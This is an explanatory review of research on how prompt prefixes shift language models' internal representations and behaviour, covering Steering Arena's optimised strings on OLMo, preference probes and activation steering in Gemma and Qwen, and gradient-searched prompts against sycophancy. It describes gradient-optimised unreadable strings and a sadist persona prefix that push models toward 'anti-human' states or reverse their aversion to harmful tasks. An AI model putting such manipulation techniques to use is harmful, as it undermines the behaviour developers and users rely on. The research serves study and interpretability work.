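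A study by Smith, Ratliff and Nosek is a counterexample from outside the meta-analysis, which covered only associations that people already had. They presented new policy proposals to two samples of more than 600 people and attributed each proposal at random to Democrats or Republicans. The party label changed people's stated opinions, and the change in implicit attitudes accounted for the whole effect. However, the stated opinions and implicit attitudes were about the same proposal, so the outcome was much closer to the implicit measure than a decision about where to sit would be.

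### Where the comparison with language models holds

Like a priming study, a prefix experiment has a brief cue, an internal measure that seems to respond to it, and a more distant outcome that the researcher hopes will follow. The researcher also has many choices in how to measure the shift, including which layer to use, whether to take the last token or an average over several, and whether to use the projection or the cosine.

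Trying three layers, two ways of choosing tokens and both measures makes 12 tests. As in a priming study with several outcomes, each test adds a chance of a false positive. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 46%. Neighbouring layers tend to give similar results, so the real chance is lower, but it is still well above 5%. Trying other prompts or ways of scoring answers raises it further. The remedies that psychologists adopted, such as fixing the analysis in advance and reporting every outcome, apply here without change.

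### Where it breaks down

The biggest difference is that a prefix is part of the question. Psychologists try to keep people from connecting the cue with the task by presenting the two as separate studies, because a participant who saw the connection, as in the professor experiment, would make the result harder to interpret. A language model receives the prefix and the prompt as one text, and training a chatbot to do what users want makes it likely that "Every person deserves care" will work as a hint about the answer the user hopes for. We should therefore expect bigger effects than in the human replications, but a big effect may only show that the model follows hints.

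An early experiment shows how much the framing matters. In *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*, Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023) tested GPT-3, which predates ChatGPT, for semantic priming. They gave the model either a related or an unrelated word, then asked whether a string of letters could form a word. They spread the letters far apart to make the task harder. They measured the probability of "yes" as a share of the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

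When the text explicitly identified the first word as a word, a related first word raised this share from 0.56 to 0.76 for four-letter targets, and by similar amounts for longer ones. When the first word stood alone, the effect vanished, and for four-letter targets it reversed slightly, from 0.79 to 0.74. The related words were the same in both versions, so relatedness alone was not enough to produce the effect. Shaki and colleagues suggest that the model's attention may focus more on the first word when the text makes it look relevant to the question.

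Other differences make models easier to study than people. Researchers can run the same model with and without a prefix, and nothing carries over from one run to the next, which avoids the main drawback of within-person studies. They can read a model's activations directly, whereas implicit measures in people rely on key presses, which also reflect tiredness and motor speed. If a study of a model finds no mediation, that kind of noise can't be the reason, although the direction may not represent what the researchers think it does. For one-word answers, they can often use the model's probabilities instead of drawing samples.

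When sampling is necessary, collecting 8,724 short answers from a model is a small job, whereas recruiting that many people, the number needed to detect the hostility effect, would be a huge undertaking for a psychology department. But more answers only make the estimate more precise for that model, that prefix and those prompts. Shaki and colleagues compare testing one model to testing a single participant, and they varied the wording of their questions to get more than one observation. Rewording helps show whether an effect depends on one phrasing, but not whether another model would respond the same way. Very large samples also make trivial differences statistically significant, as happened with the two tiny effects in opposite directions in the hostility replication.

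### Priming tests on newer models

Two studies from 2026 tested a wider range of models. They examined whether a cue changes the output but did not measure shifts along a value direction, so they provide evidence about the average effect but not about dose-response or mediation.

*IMPLICITMEMBENCH* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark, run on 17 models, that includes 100 priming tests. In each test, a model read either a vivid passage on a theme such as an Arctic expedition or, as a control, a dry technical text. After two rounds of neutral technical conversation, it did a creative task such as naming a product or writing a tagline. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, compared the two outputs and scored how much the theme had influenced the output that followed the vivid passage. Average scores ranged from 43 to 52, where 25 to 40 means a moderate influence and 45 to 60 a strong one.

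The theme clearly seems to survive the interruption, but the size of the effect depends on the judge. Two creative answers differ even without a cue, and comparing two outputs that both followed neutral text would show how high the judge scores such pairs. Qin and colleagues applied limits meant to exclude coincidental similarities, and a second judge ranked the models in nearly the same order on the benchmark as a whole. They also found that models with higher priming scores broke more of the task's explicit rules, with a correlation of 0.63, which they interpret as a sign that the theme affects style in a way that interferes with the task. The cue is also much more closely related to wording than to a choice about how to treat someone.

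Ong (2026) tested such a choice in *The Effects of Visual Priming on Cooperative Behavior in Vision-Language Models*, using six models from 2024 or early 2025 that could process images as well as text. The models played single-round games of prisoner's dilemma, in which both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Each player lost 1 dollar if both cooperated and 3 if both defected. If only one defected, that player lost nothing and the other lost 5. Along with the rules, the model saw an irrelevant picture of someone being either kind and helpful or selfish and aggressive. Ong used 30 pictures of each type and ran 200 games with each picture.

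| Model | Defected after kind images | Defected after selfish images | Difference in points | Reported d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.3% | 1.6% | 1.3 | 1.31 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1.6% | 7.0% | 5.4 | 1.63 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 91.7% | 96.7% | 5.0 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL | 29.8% | 38.4% | 8.6 | 1.97 |
| Pixtral-12B | 63.2% | 73.3% | 10.1 | 1.24 |
| Llama 3.2 | 79.4% | 79.5% | 0.1 | 0.01 |

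Five of the six models defected significantly more often after selfish images. Their values of d are much larger than those from human priming, but the two aren't comparable. In the human studies, d is the difference between conditions divided by the variation between individual people. Ong divides by the variation between pictures, after averaging 200 answers for each, which removes most of the randomness in single answers. GPT-4o can therefore have a d of 1.31 even though its choices changed in about one round out of 80. The usual formula, applied to the same averages and standard deviations, also gives values about 30% lower. The differences in percentage points are a better measure of how much behaviour changed.

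In rounds without an image, Pixtral defected 37% of the time, compared with 63% after kind images and 73% after selfish ones. Most of the increase came from adding any image at all, so comparing only kind images with no image would wrongly suggest that kindness makes Pixtral more selfish. Only comparing kind with selfish images isolates the effect of their content. For the same reason, a prefix about kindness needs to be compared with a neutral text of similar length.

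A test with colours produced the largest effect. Ong showed the models the table of payoffs with cooperation in green and defection in red, or the other way round. Gemini defected in 38% of rounds when defection was red and in 96% when it was green. With 1,000 rounds for each version, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the experiment used only one pair of images, so the result may not hold for other coloured tables. Green may also have worked as a recommendation, which would make the effect closer to following advice than to priming.

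If the kind and selfish pictures worked only as hints about what the user wanted, telling the model to ignore the image should have removed their effect. In GPT-4o, this instruction cut the average gap between kind and selfish images from 2.5 defections per 200 rounds to 0.6. The gap fell only from 16.5 to 14.3 in Qwen and from 19.0 to 15.4 in Pixtral, so the pictures probably did more than hint in those models, unless such small models are bad at following the instruction. Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the choice reduced the gap far more, to 4.4 in Qwen and 1.4 in Pixtral. Effects found in immediate answers may therefore overstate how much a cue affects a model that reasons before it acts.

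## What happened when one project tested prefixes on both measures?

Unlike the priming tests on newer models, Steering Arena (2026) measured both representation shifts and behaviour for the same prefixes. It is a public contest to find short texts that shift a language model's representations along a "pro-human" direction, with a separate study of what the model writes after some of those texts. Soham Padia, a student researcher at Northeastern University, built it independently on almost no budget. The behavioural findings come from only one model, and nobody else appears to have replicated them.

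The model is OLMo-3-32B, an open base model trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. It is therefore less likely than a chatbot to treat a prefix as a hint about what the user wants, but it will still tend to continue a gentle passage in a gentle tone.

### How the contest scores a text

Padia used a language model to draft 135 pairs of responses covering 15 values, including empathy, fairness, privacy and accountability. The two responses in a pair answered the same prompt at about the same length, but one showed more concern for people. Padia trained a logistic probe on the activations at the last token of each response, removed the parts of the resulting direction that tracked response length and sentiment, and scaled it to unit length to get the direction d.

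Contestants submit a short text s, which can be a sentence, a row of symbols or gibberish. The server places it before 16 fixed, neutral prompts x₁ to x₁₆ and averages the shift in cosine at the last token:

score(s) = (1/16) Σᵢ [cos(h(s + xᵢ), d) − cos(h(xᵢ), d)]

Steering Arena ranks the most positive scores on a pro-human board and the most negative on an anti-human board. It runs in seasons, each with its own fixed model, layers, direction and prompts, so scores from different seasons are not comparable. The behaviour study used the second season, whose scores were based on activations at layer 24 of 64.

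The highest pro-human score in that study was +0.1077. If a state starts at right angles to d, a shift of that size turns it about 6 degrees towards d. The string that produced this score is unreadable. One contestant, Jesse Li, had optimised strings for the score with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an automated search that improves a string one token at a time. At each step, the search uses the model's gradients to estimate which replacements would raise the score, tries a batch of them and keeps the best. Li's scores rose with the number of tokens in the string, and each doubling of the search effort added a roughly constant amount. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) tested searches related to Greedy Coordinate Gradient that also try to keep the text fluent.

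### Does the direction track kindness?

Padia checked d against several other properties that might separate the pairs. On independent text, d's cosine was 0.000 with a direction for positive sentiment and 0.002 with one for length. OLMo's activations at each layer contain 5,120 numbers, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine of around 1/√5120, or 0.014. Both results are therefore as low as chance would produce, partly because Padia had removed length and sentiment when constructing d.

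A more serious concern was that the kinder response in a pair often did something constructive while the other avoided acting. That difference alone could separate most of the pairs. The second season's direction had a cosine of 0.15 with a direction for action, which is a small overlap but about ten times the chance level. Steering Arena removed this overlap in the third season, reducing the cosine to 0.004.

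The most direct check used six pairs in which both options were equally assertive, such as confronting a problem while either respecting everyone involved or humiliating them. The kind option scored higher along the direction d in all six pairs, which would happen by chance once in 64 attempts, and the gap was about 74% as large as in the training pairs. But six pairs is a small sample, and the training pairs lean towards office life. The checks support the claim that d separates kind from cruel text, but not the broader claim that it captures human values in general.

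Padia had also worried that the difference of means and the probe gave rather different directions, with a cosine of only about 0.40 between them. The two directions behaved alike in a later preregistered test, and Padia withdrew the caveat.

Reading a value from activations was much easier than using it to change behaviour. At layers 16, 24, 32, 40 and 48, a direction learned from the pairs separated held-out examples perfectly, so probe accuracy could not help in choosing which of these layers to steer. Steering worked cleanly at layer 24, became unstable at high strength at layer 32, and did almost nothing at layers 40 and 48. Adding d at layer 24 reliably made the text kinder, but subtracting it rarely made the text callous and sometimes made it more considerate.

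### What the high scores consist of

Early in the contest, strings of punctuation outscored a plain instruction to be kind and honest. Padia suspected that the punctuation was shifting the state at random and that some of this movement happened to fall along d. To test this, Padia devised a specificity score, which compares how far the state moves along d with how far the same movement would carry it along a random direction.

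Scale every activation to unit length, and let δᵢ be the change that the text causes in the activation for prompt i. The contest score is then the average of δᵢ·d. Let r be the typical (root-mean-square) length of the δᵢ, and H = 5,120. Along random directions, the individual shifts average zero and have a standard deviation of r/√H. Specificity is the score measured in these units:

z = score / (r/√H) = √H × cos(δ̄, d) × |δ̄|/r

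Here δ̄ is the average of the δᵢ. The last factor, coherence, equals 1 if the text moves the state in the same way for every prompt and approaches 0 if the movements cancel out. The maximum of z is √5120 (about 71.6), which a text reaches only if it moves every state by the same amount exactly along d.

Padia expected the punctuation strings to fall in the ranking, but one rose from 17th to 10th because it moved the states for all 16 prompts in a similar way and partly along d. Overall, specificity and score had a correlation of 0.934, so specificity did little to separate meaningful texts from gibberish.

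When the board had about 170 entries, none had a specificity above 2.0. At that value, the shift along d is 2.8% of the length of the text's typical movement (2/71.6). Even with perfect coherence, about one random direction in 44 would score at least as high. A text can therefore rank near the top of a kindness board while nearly all of its effect on the state is in directions other than d.

The optimised string that later took first place must have had a specificity above 2.0. Two unit vectors can be at most 2 apart, so r cannot exceed 2, and a score of 0.1077 implies a specificity of at least 0.1077 × 71.6 / 2, or about 3.9. The string's specificity was still a small fraction of the maximum, unless it moved the states very little overall.

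### Do the scores carry over to other models and layers?

Padia learned new directions from the same 135 pairs in two other models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, and rescored 80 entries. Across all 80, the rankings from different models correlated at 0.45 to 0.61, but the results differed greatly between groups of entries.

| Entries | Same sign in both Llama models | Rank correlation between OLMo and Llama-70B |
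|---|---|---|
| Top 30 pro-human | 33% | −0.45 |
| Top 30 anti-human | 80% | +0.43 |
| 20 from the middle | 0% | about 0 |

The signs of the pro-human entries matched in both Llama models little more often than the 25% expected if each sign were a coin flip. The top readable entries, which praised the value of human beings, scored about +0.03 in OLMo and below zero in Llama-70B. Readability did not determine which entries carried over to the Llama models, since strings of symbols did so about as often as ordinary prose.

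Padia suggests that models share a representation of contempt but differ more in how they represent extreme kindness. A simpler possibility is that almost any added text lowered the score in one of the Llama models. Anti-human entries would then keep their sign and pro-human entries would lose it, whatever they contained. The middle entries offer some support for this, since about five of the 20 would have matched by chance and none did. But a general drop in the score would not explain why the rank correlations differ in sign, so Padia's explanation may still be partly right.

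For the third season, Steering Arena replaced layer 24 with an average over layers 19, 23, 27 and 31. Rescoring all 618 second-season entries hardly changed their order (rank correlation 0.95), and the same optimised string stayed first. The new layers surround layer 24, which the search had targeted, and neighbouring layers resemble each other. A supplementary score is each entry's weakest result across layers 15, 23, 31 and 39. Half of the top 20 entries on this score were readable English, compared with none of the top 20 on the main score.

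### What the model wrote

For the behaviour study, Padia compared seven prefixes with no prefix at all.

| Condition | Contest score |
|---|---|
| Pro-human winner, an unreadable optimised string | +0.1077 |
| Plain instruction to be kind | +0.0403 |
| Nonsense syllables | +0.0071 |
| Fluent Italian | +0.0014 |
| No prefix | 0 |
| Explicit instruction to be cruel | −0.0274 |
| Sentence telling the model it is two months old | −0.0317 |
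| Anti-human winner | −0.1291 |

OLMo continued 50 sentence openings under each condition, producing 400 continuations of 40 tokens each. The openings described everyday friction, such as a new colleague making a mistake, and none appeared among the 16 scoring prompts. The model always took the most probable next token, so each opening had one repeatable continuation per condition.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and one person compared texts written with and without a prefix, without knowing which was which. The person judged 54 pairs. AI judges often favour whichever text comes first, so the study presented every pair in both orders and counted a preference only if the same text won both times. OLMo had failed this test in an earlier trial, giving no preference or contradictory ones on 58% to 72% of pairs. The judges also rated kindness and noted features such as repetition, incoherence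 and moralising.

After the optimised string, OLMo wrote more kindly. The human preferred the text with the prefix 14 times and the text without it twice. If the prefix made no difference, each preference would be a coin flip, and the chance of 14 or more out of 16 would be

(120 + 16 + 1) / 2¹⁶ = 137 / 65,536 = 0.0021

The three numbers in the bracket count the ways to get 14, 15 and 16. Doubling the result to include equally lopsided outcomes in the other direction gives p = 0.004, as Steering Arena reports. The 95% confidence interval for the true preference rate is wide, at about 62% to 98%, and the test cannot show whether another reader would have agreed. The AI judges also rated the texts with a prefix as kinder than those without one, DeepSeek by 0.556 points (p = 0.005) and Claude by 0.796 points (p = 0.0005).

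The search for this string used only activations and did not reward kind writing, so it could not have fitted the string to the judges' scoring. This makes the result more interesting than an ordinary correlation between two properties of a prompt. The nonsense and Italian prefixes had no detectable effect, which is evidence against the idea that any strange text makes OLMo's writing kinder.

### The drifting baseline

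Padia first published larger effects, +0.87 for DeepSeek and +0.91 for Claude, and corrected them on 27 August 2026. The judges had rated the 50 texts without a prefix again for each comparison, and their ratings depended on which other texts appeared alongside. DeepSeek gave the same 50 texts an average of 2.77 next to the pro-human winner's texts and 3.39 next to the anti-human winner's. That difference of 0.62 was about 71% of the +0.87 originally reported for DeepSeek.

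This problem extends beyond kindness. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) found that AI judges changed their ratings of the same answer when the answers from others shown alongside it changed. The ratings shifted in opposite directions for different judges.

When Padia recalculated all the effects against a single fixed set of baseline ratings, they shrank by 13% to 37%, and none changed sign. A fixed baseline may not remove the whole problem, because if a kind text made the plain text beside it look less kind, the plain text may also have made the kind one look kinder. Rating each text alone would avoid this, as *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) did when evaluating a dental hygiene coach. The human's 14 preferences don't need a baseline, since each is a choice within a pair.

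### When the text falls apart

The winning anti-human prefix originally produced an equally clear result, making the text 0.86 points less kind (p = 0.0005), but Padia withdrew it. One judge found that the text got stuck in repetition in 39 of the 50 continuations, and the other found this in 30. When the human compared these texts with those written without a prefix, they chose the anti-human text as kinder 14 times and the other text 3 times (p = 0.013), whereas the AI judge had rated the anti-human text less kind.

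Both verdicts make some sense. Asked which of two texts is kinder, one rater may penalise a phrase repeated over and over for its lack of warmth, while another may favour it for its lack of malice. The question has no good answer when one of the texts is only repetition, and forcing a choice makes a breakdown in the writing look like a change in values.

The AI judges' agreement with the human fell accordingly. For the pro-human winner, Claude matched the human on 80% of pairs in which both reached a verdict, and DeepSeek on 83%. For the anti-human winner, Claude matched on 55% and DeepSeek on 33%. Padia pools these results and reports 81% agreement on coherent text and 42% on degenerate text (p = 0.005). The 81% is close to what researchers find elsewhere. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites agreement of over 80% between strong AI judges and people on general chat. For steered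 text, *MetaSteer* (2026) compared GPT-4o-mini's scores with one person's on 50 outputs and found a correlation of about 0.70 within pairs of ratings.

The data don't fully support Padia's conclusion that AI ratings are trustworthy exactly when the text is coherent. On the plain instruction to be kind, Claude agreed with the human 82% of the time but DeepSeek only 55%. Unless those continuations were also incoherent, coherence can't be the only thing that matters. The samples are also tiny, with at most 16 or 17 pairs behind each percentage for the two winners. Swapping the order of the texts doesn't solve the problem either, because it tests only whether a judge is stable. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) likewise points out that a judge can repeat its own scores closely and still disagree with people.

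Repetition also affects the favourable result. Without a prefix, the two judges found OLMo looping in 14 and 12 of the 50 continuations, but after the pro-human winner they found it looping in only one. If AI judges mark repetitive text as unkind, some of their +0.556 and +0.796 may reflect better rather than kinder writing. The human rater's preference is harder to explain this way, because this rater tended to find degenerate text kinder, which would have favoured the continuations without a prefix.

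Counting loops mechanically would at least remove the disagreement between 39 and 30. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) scanned its outputs for loops with fixed rules, such as flagging any phrase of up to 40 characters that repeated at least five times in a row at the end of the text. Another option is to prevent loops. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) penalised repetition during generation and filtered the sentences before blind human raters saw them. This makes the texts easier to rate but can hide the damage done by a prefix or steering vector.

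### Average effect, dose-response and mediation

The evidence that the winning pro-human prefix has an average effect is good but narrow. It is the only prefix on which all three raters agreed, but all 50 openings were about dealing with other people, where kindness was already at issue. Its effect, if any, on texts about other subjects, such as tax law, is unknown. A blind re-rating found no clear drop in honesty (−0.108, p = 0.55), but 45 of the 50 openings gave the model no occasion to be honest or dishonest.

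The effect may also come from the words in the string. The string has 19 words, including three first names and several words about feelings and conflict, while the nonsense control has six words and none of that content. The effect remained with all three raters when Padia dropped every pair in which one of the emotional words or names reappeared in the output, but words can set a gentle tone without reappearing.

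Padia suggests a useful control, shuffling the winning string's tokens, but has not run it. If the shuffled string scored much lower but still made the text kinder, the words would be the likelier explanation for the kinder text. If both effects vanished, the result would be harder to interpret, because optimised strings are fragile. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) replaced single tokens in optimised and natural prompts with a blank marker, and found that the output generally changed more for the optimised ones, even when the replaced token looked meaningless. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) looked for the same fragility inside the model by deleting the activation features that best distinguished the two kinds of prompt. In most layers, the deletions affected both kinds about equally.

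The study cannot establish a dose-response relationship between shift and kindness. It has eight conditions, including the baseline, and withdrawing the anti-human winner leaves six prefixes. Two of those score close to zero by design. Even if shift and kindness had a correlation of 0.8 across the six prefixes, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.03 to 0.98. The correlation would also depend mostly on the highest-scoring prefix, whose score is 2.7 times the next highest.

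The explicit instruction to be cruel moved the model's state less far in the anti-human direction (−0.0274) than the sentence about being two months old (−0.0317). The instruction would probably still make the model's writing crueller than the sentence about its age would, so the order of these two scores looks like a poor guide to the order of their effects. The comparison isn't decisive, because a base model may not follow the instruction.

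Padia did not cancel the shift along d while leaving the winning string in place, so it remains untested whether the string affects the text through that shift. The steering results make this plausible, because adding d at layer 24 also made the text kinder. But that worked at strengths of 0.5 to 1 times the length of the activation. If the state starts at right angles to d, such steering raises its cosine with d by 0.45 to 0.71, four to seven times as much as the winning string does, so the steering results don't show that the string's smaller shift is enough to make the text kinder.

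The two control prefixes are less useful here than Padia first thought. Both had scores near zero, but the total distance they moved the state differed from the winner's by 28% and 18%. Steering Arena originally described them as matched to the winner on that distance. Their results still suggest that moving the state roughly that far, without a shift along d, is not enough to make OLMo kinder.

Padia says the biggest gap is the lack of a random-direction control for the search. Li's method might produce strings full of names and feelings, or strings that stop OLMo from looping, whichever direction it optimises. Random directions can have visible effects. In *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas that models adopt, 40% to 72% of random steering vectors passed the screen for producing an effect, depending on the layer. Their effects were much less consistent than those of features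 learned from the model, and none of the vectors produced the model's usual assistant persona. To attribute the kinder writing to d, Padia would need to show that raters do not also prefer the writing that results from strings optimised just as hard along random directions.

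## Where has the shift tracked what the model does?

The best evidence for a link comes from *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026), which studied which tasks two open models prefer, Gemma-3-27B and the much larger Qwen-3.5-122B. It learned a direction from a model's own choices, whereas Steering Arena used example texts written by another model and measured behaviour for only a few prefixes. The study then used short instructions to change the model's choices and compared the change in choices with the representation shift for each task.

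### From choices to a score

Gilg and colleagues showed the model two tasks at a time, such as a maths problem and a request for a story, and had it choose one to complete. They drew 6,000 tasks from five public collections, including everyday requests, competition maths and harmful requests. They randomised the order within each pair so that a tendency to pick the first task would not distort the results.

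To turn the choices into numbers, they gave each task a utility μ, a score for how strongly the model favours it, and looked for the scores that made the observed choices most likely. In their type of model, the probability of choosing task A over task B depends only on the difference between the two utilities:

P(A over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a number into a probability. Equal utilities give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 84%, and a lead of 2 gives 98%. The project's earlier write-up, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, reports that three repeat runs with Gemma produced nearly the same utilities as the first (r = 0.94), so the choices are stable enough to be worth predicting.

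Next, the researchers gave the model each task by itself and recorded the activation x at the end of the user's message, before the model had written anything. A linear probe estimated the utility from that activation:

μ̂ = w·x + b

They fitted the weights w and the constant b on 4,000 tasks using ridge regression, which penalises large weights so that the probe doesn't fit noise. If a prefix changes the activation from x to x′, the probe's score changes by w·(x′ − x). This change is the representation shift along w, multiplied by the length of w.

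On new tasks, the probe's scores correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. When the researchers left a whole topic, such as maths or fiction, out of the training data and tested the probe on that topic, the correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87.

### Adding "you adore cheese"

A probe that predicts which tasks a model likes by default may not track how a prefix changes the model's choices. To test this, the researchers wrote instructions for and against eight subjects, such as "You adore cheese" and "You hate cheese". According to the earlier write-up, the probe had not been trained on these subjects, and each subject had six new tasks. The researchers measured how much each instruction changed the probe's score for a task and the model's probability of choosing that task. On tasks about the instruction's subject, the two changes had a correlation of about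 0.95, and the pattern held in both models.

The earlier write-up gives a correlation of 0.65 in Gemma when unrelated tasks are included. One reason it isn't higher may be that Gemma chooses an unrelated task less often when the alternative is about cheese, which a probe that reads each task alone cannot detect.

The 0.95 correlation firmly establishes that the score and the choice move in the same direction, but it is weaker evidence that they move in proportion, because it combines instructions that push in opposite directions. If all the favourable instructions raised both measures by about the same amount, and all the unfavourable ones lowered them by that amount, the points would form two clusters. If each cluster's centre were about 4.4 within-cluster standard deviations from the midpoint on both measures, the overall correlation would be 0.95 even if larger shifts did not go with larger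 changes inside either cluster.

The correlations in other tests are harder to explain by two clusters. In one test, the instruction concerned a subject that then appeared in a different kind of task. For example, a model told to hate cheese was given a maths problem about cheese. The model's usual preference for maths conflicted with the instruction, but the changes still correlated at 0.86. When instructions praised one element and disparaged the other ("You love cheese; you find math tedious"), the correlation was 0.88.

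The earlier write-up also measured a full new set of utilities under the simple instructions. These barely correlated with the default utilities (r = 0.11), but the original probe predicted them well above that level (r = 0.63) from activations recorded with the instruction in place. It picked the preferred task of a pair 66% of the time, compared with 77% without an instruction and 50% for guessing. These results are probably the fairest summary of how well the probe tracks graded preferences after a prefix has changed them.

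In a last variant, the researchers changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography to make the character either fascinated or bored by something, such as TED talks on AI. They then compared probe scores for 50 tasks under the two versions. The task that matched the edited sentence ranked first in 36 of 40 comparisons in Gemma and 26 of 28 in Qwen. A small part of a longer prefix can therefore produce a specific shift.

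### What the text encoder rules out

A probe might predict choices without detecting anything like a preference. For example, if a model usually picks maths, a probe that detects maths will do well. Gilg and colleagues checked this by training a second probe to predict the same utilities from the output of a text encoder, a separate model that converts text into a list of numbers summarising its content. The probes on Gemma's and Qwen's own activations did better, and their advantage grew on topics left out of training. In the earlier write-up, a much smaller encoder reached a correlation of 0.35 on left-out topics, while Gemma reached 0.82. The version of Gemma that had not yet been trained as a chatbot reached 0.63, so a good part of the signal was there before that training.

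The more demanding comparison used a prefix that casts the model as a sadist called Damien Kross. The researchers paired each of 500 harmful tasks with a harmless task on the same topic and took the probe's score at the end of a prewritten answer. With no persona, Gemma's probe scored the harmful tasks 4.52 lower on average than the harmless ones. With the sadist prefix, it scored them 1.15 higher. For the encoder's probe, the difference on the same conversations went from −3.23 to −1.01, so it still scored the harmful tasks lower, but by a smaller margin.

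The tasks stayed the same, so their content can't explain the reversal. The wording of the whole conversation, as far as this encoder could capture it, didn't explain it either. But a better encoder might have captured more, and this one did reverse its ranking of true and false statements after an instruction to lie. The reversal on harmful tasks also occurred only in Gemma, at the end of an answer. In Qwen, and at the end of the user's message in both models, the gap shrank but did not reverse.

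The probe predicts preferences less well when a prefix overturns the model's usual ones. The sadist's measured utilities had a slightly negative correlation with the default ones (−0.15), while the default probe's predictions correlated with them at +0.24. This is better than assuming the model's preferences hadn't changed, but it accounts for only about 6% of the variation. In the earlier write-up, the correlation for the same character was −0.16.

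### Does the direction drive the choice?

Gilg and colleagues also changed Gemma's activations directly. With two tasks in the prompt, they added the preference direction at the tokens of one task and subtracted it at the tokens of the other, by at most 6% of the typical length of an activation. Over 150 pairs of tasks, the probability of choosing the steered task went from about 0.01 at one end of this range to 0.99 at the other. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

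The researchers chose this range of strengths after seeing the results, and they had also used some of the tasks to choose the layer. Neither is likely to explain a swing of 98 percentage points. Steering only one of the two tasks had about half the effect. The steering was also weaker than Steering Arena's, which was at least half the length of an activation, so it was closer in size to the shift a prefix might cause.

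The earlier write-up found a change of only about 17 percentage points, on 300 pairs where the model had no firm preference. The choice of layer probably explains most of the difference. The earlier experiment used the direction from layer 31, where the probe read preferences best. The later one found that steering worked mainly at layers 17 to 26 and best at layer 23. The best layer for reading a preference isn't necessarily the best layer for changing it.

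When the researchers removed the component along the preference direction from every token, Gemma made the same choice in 98% to 99% of pairs. Removing a random direction changed more choices, leaving 75% to 97% the same. So the preference direction can control the choice, but the model doesn't need it. Gilg and colleagues suggest that many other directions also carry the information, or that one direction out of 5,376 is too little to remove. Random directions may have had a larger effect because they overlapped more with the few very large numbers that activations often contain, so that deleting them removed more of the state.

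This deletion test did not include an added instruction, so it doesn't show whether "you adore cheese" changes Gemma's behaviour through the measured shift. Nobody cancelled the shift with the instruction in place, and doing so might change little if Gemma's preferences are spread over many directions.

There is better evidence that the state at the end of the prompt matters as a whole. The researchers ran the same two tasks in the opposite order and copied the activations from the end of that prompt into the original run, which flipped Gemma's choice in 57% of cases. Copying at a single layer worked only between roughly layers 25 and 34. Part of what they copied encoded which position to choose ("take the second task") rather than a liking for a task. When they replaced both tasks with unrelated ones, the copied state still flipped about 31% of choices, compared with about 84% for the original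 tasks.

### Larger and closed models

At the layers tested, the probe predicted the preference better in Qwen than in Gemma, with correlations of 0.946 and 0.874, but steering changed the choice probability by at most 0.06 in Qwen, against 0.94 in Gemma. Raising the steering strength to as much as twice the length of an activation increased the change in Qwen to at most 0.17. This was a pilot with ten pairs and six layers. Qwen is also a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its components, and other research has found such models harder to steer with a single vector. *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM* likewise describes a direction that steers a Llama model but gives no comparable control over a related model trained to reason.

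The earlier write-up repeated the reading step on GPT-OSS-120B and got a correlation of 0.915. Usually only the developer can read a closed model's activations. Gilg and colleagues cite work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that found 171 directions for emotions and showed that steering along them changes what the model writes. This supports a causal role for such directions in a commercial model, but steering changes activations directly rather than through a prefix. For large models, there is good evidence that activations predict choices, but much less evidence that prefixes change those choices by shifting activations.

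### Searching for prompts that move the state

Instructions about cheese tell the model what to prefer, so it is natural that both the state and the choice respond. A search that looks only at the state puts the link under more strain. Saini, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, searched for eight-token prompts that turn the state away from an unwanted trait. Their direction v for each trait was a difference of means. For a prompt t that produces the state e(t) at its last token, the search maximised

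f(t) = −e(t)·v / |e(t)|

This is minus the cosine with v times the length of v, which is fixed. A second term penalised improbable strings of words. During the search, the researchers combined each candidate with questions from the task so that the prompt would work in context. They kept 100 candidates at a time and improved them over 1,000 rounds with a token-by-token search like the one that produced Steering Arena's winning string.

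They tested sycophancy, which here means agreeing with an opinion the user has stated; hallucination, which means choosing a false answer to a factual question; and myopia, which means preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. The error rate is the percentage of questions on which the model gave the undesirable answer a higher probability than the desirable one. The last column comes from a control in which the search used a random direction instead of v.

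| Test | Model | No added prompt | Trait direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Llama 3.1 8B | 72.5 | 49.9 | 74.1 |
| Sycophancy | Qwen 2.5 7B | 86.0 | 50.6 | 84.6 |
| Sycophancy | Gemma 3 4B | 82.0 | 62.7 | 81.5 |
| Hallucination | Llama 3.1 8B | 51.5 | 45.1 | 68.3 |
| Hallucination | Qwen 2.5 7B | 45.0 | 41.5 | 54.3 |
| Hallucination | Gemma 3 4B | 58.0 | 51.2 | 84.7 |
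| Myopia | Llama 3.1 8B | 54.0 | 38.5 | 50.5 |
| Myopia | Qwen 2.5 7B | 55.0 | 38.5 | 48.5 |
| Myopia | Gemma 3 4B | 58.0 | 34.5 | 61.0 |

Prompts found by searching with the trait direction lowered the error rate in all nine cases. They lowered the average from 62.4% to 45.8%, while plain instructions such as "Answer honestly" lowered it to 55.5%. A search that optimised the answers directly lowered it to 53.6%, so targeting the model's internal state worked better than targeting its behaviour. A second version of the method, which built its direction from a small set of interpretable features, did about as well as the first, at 46.4%.

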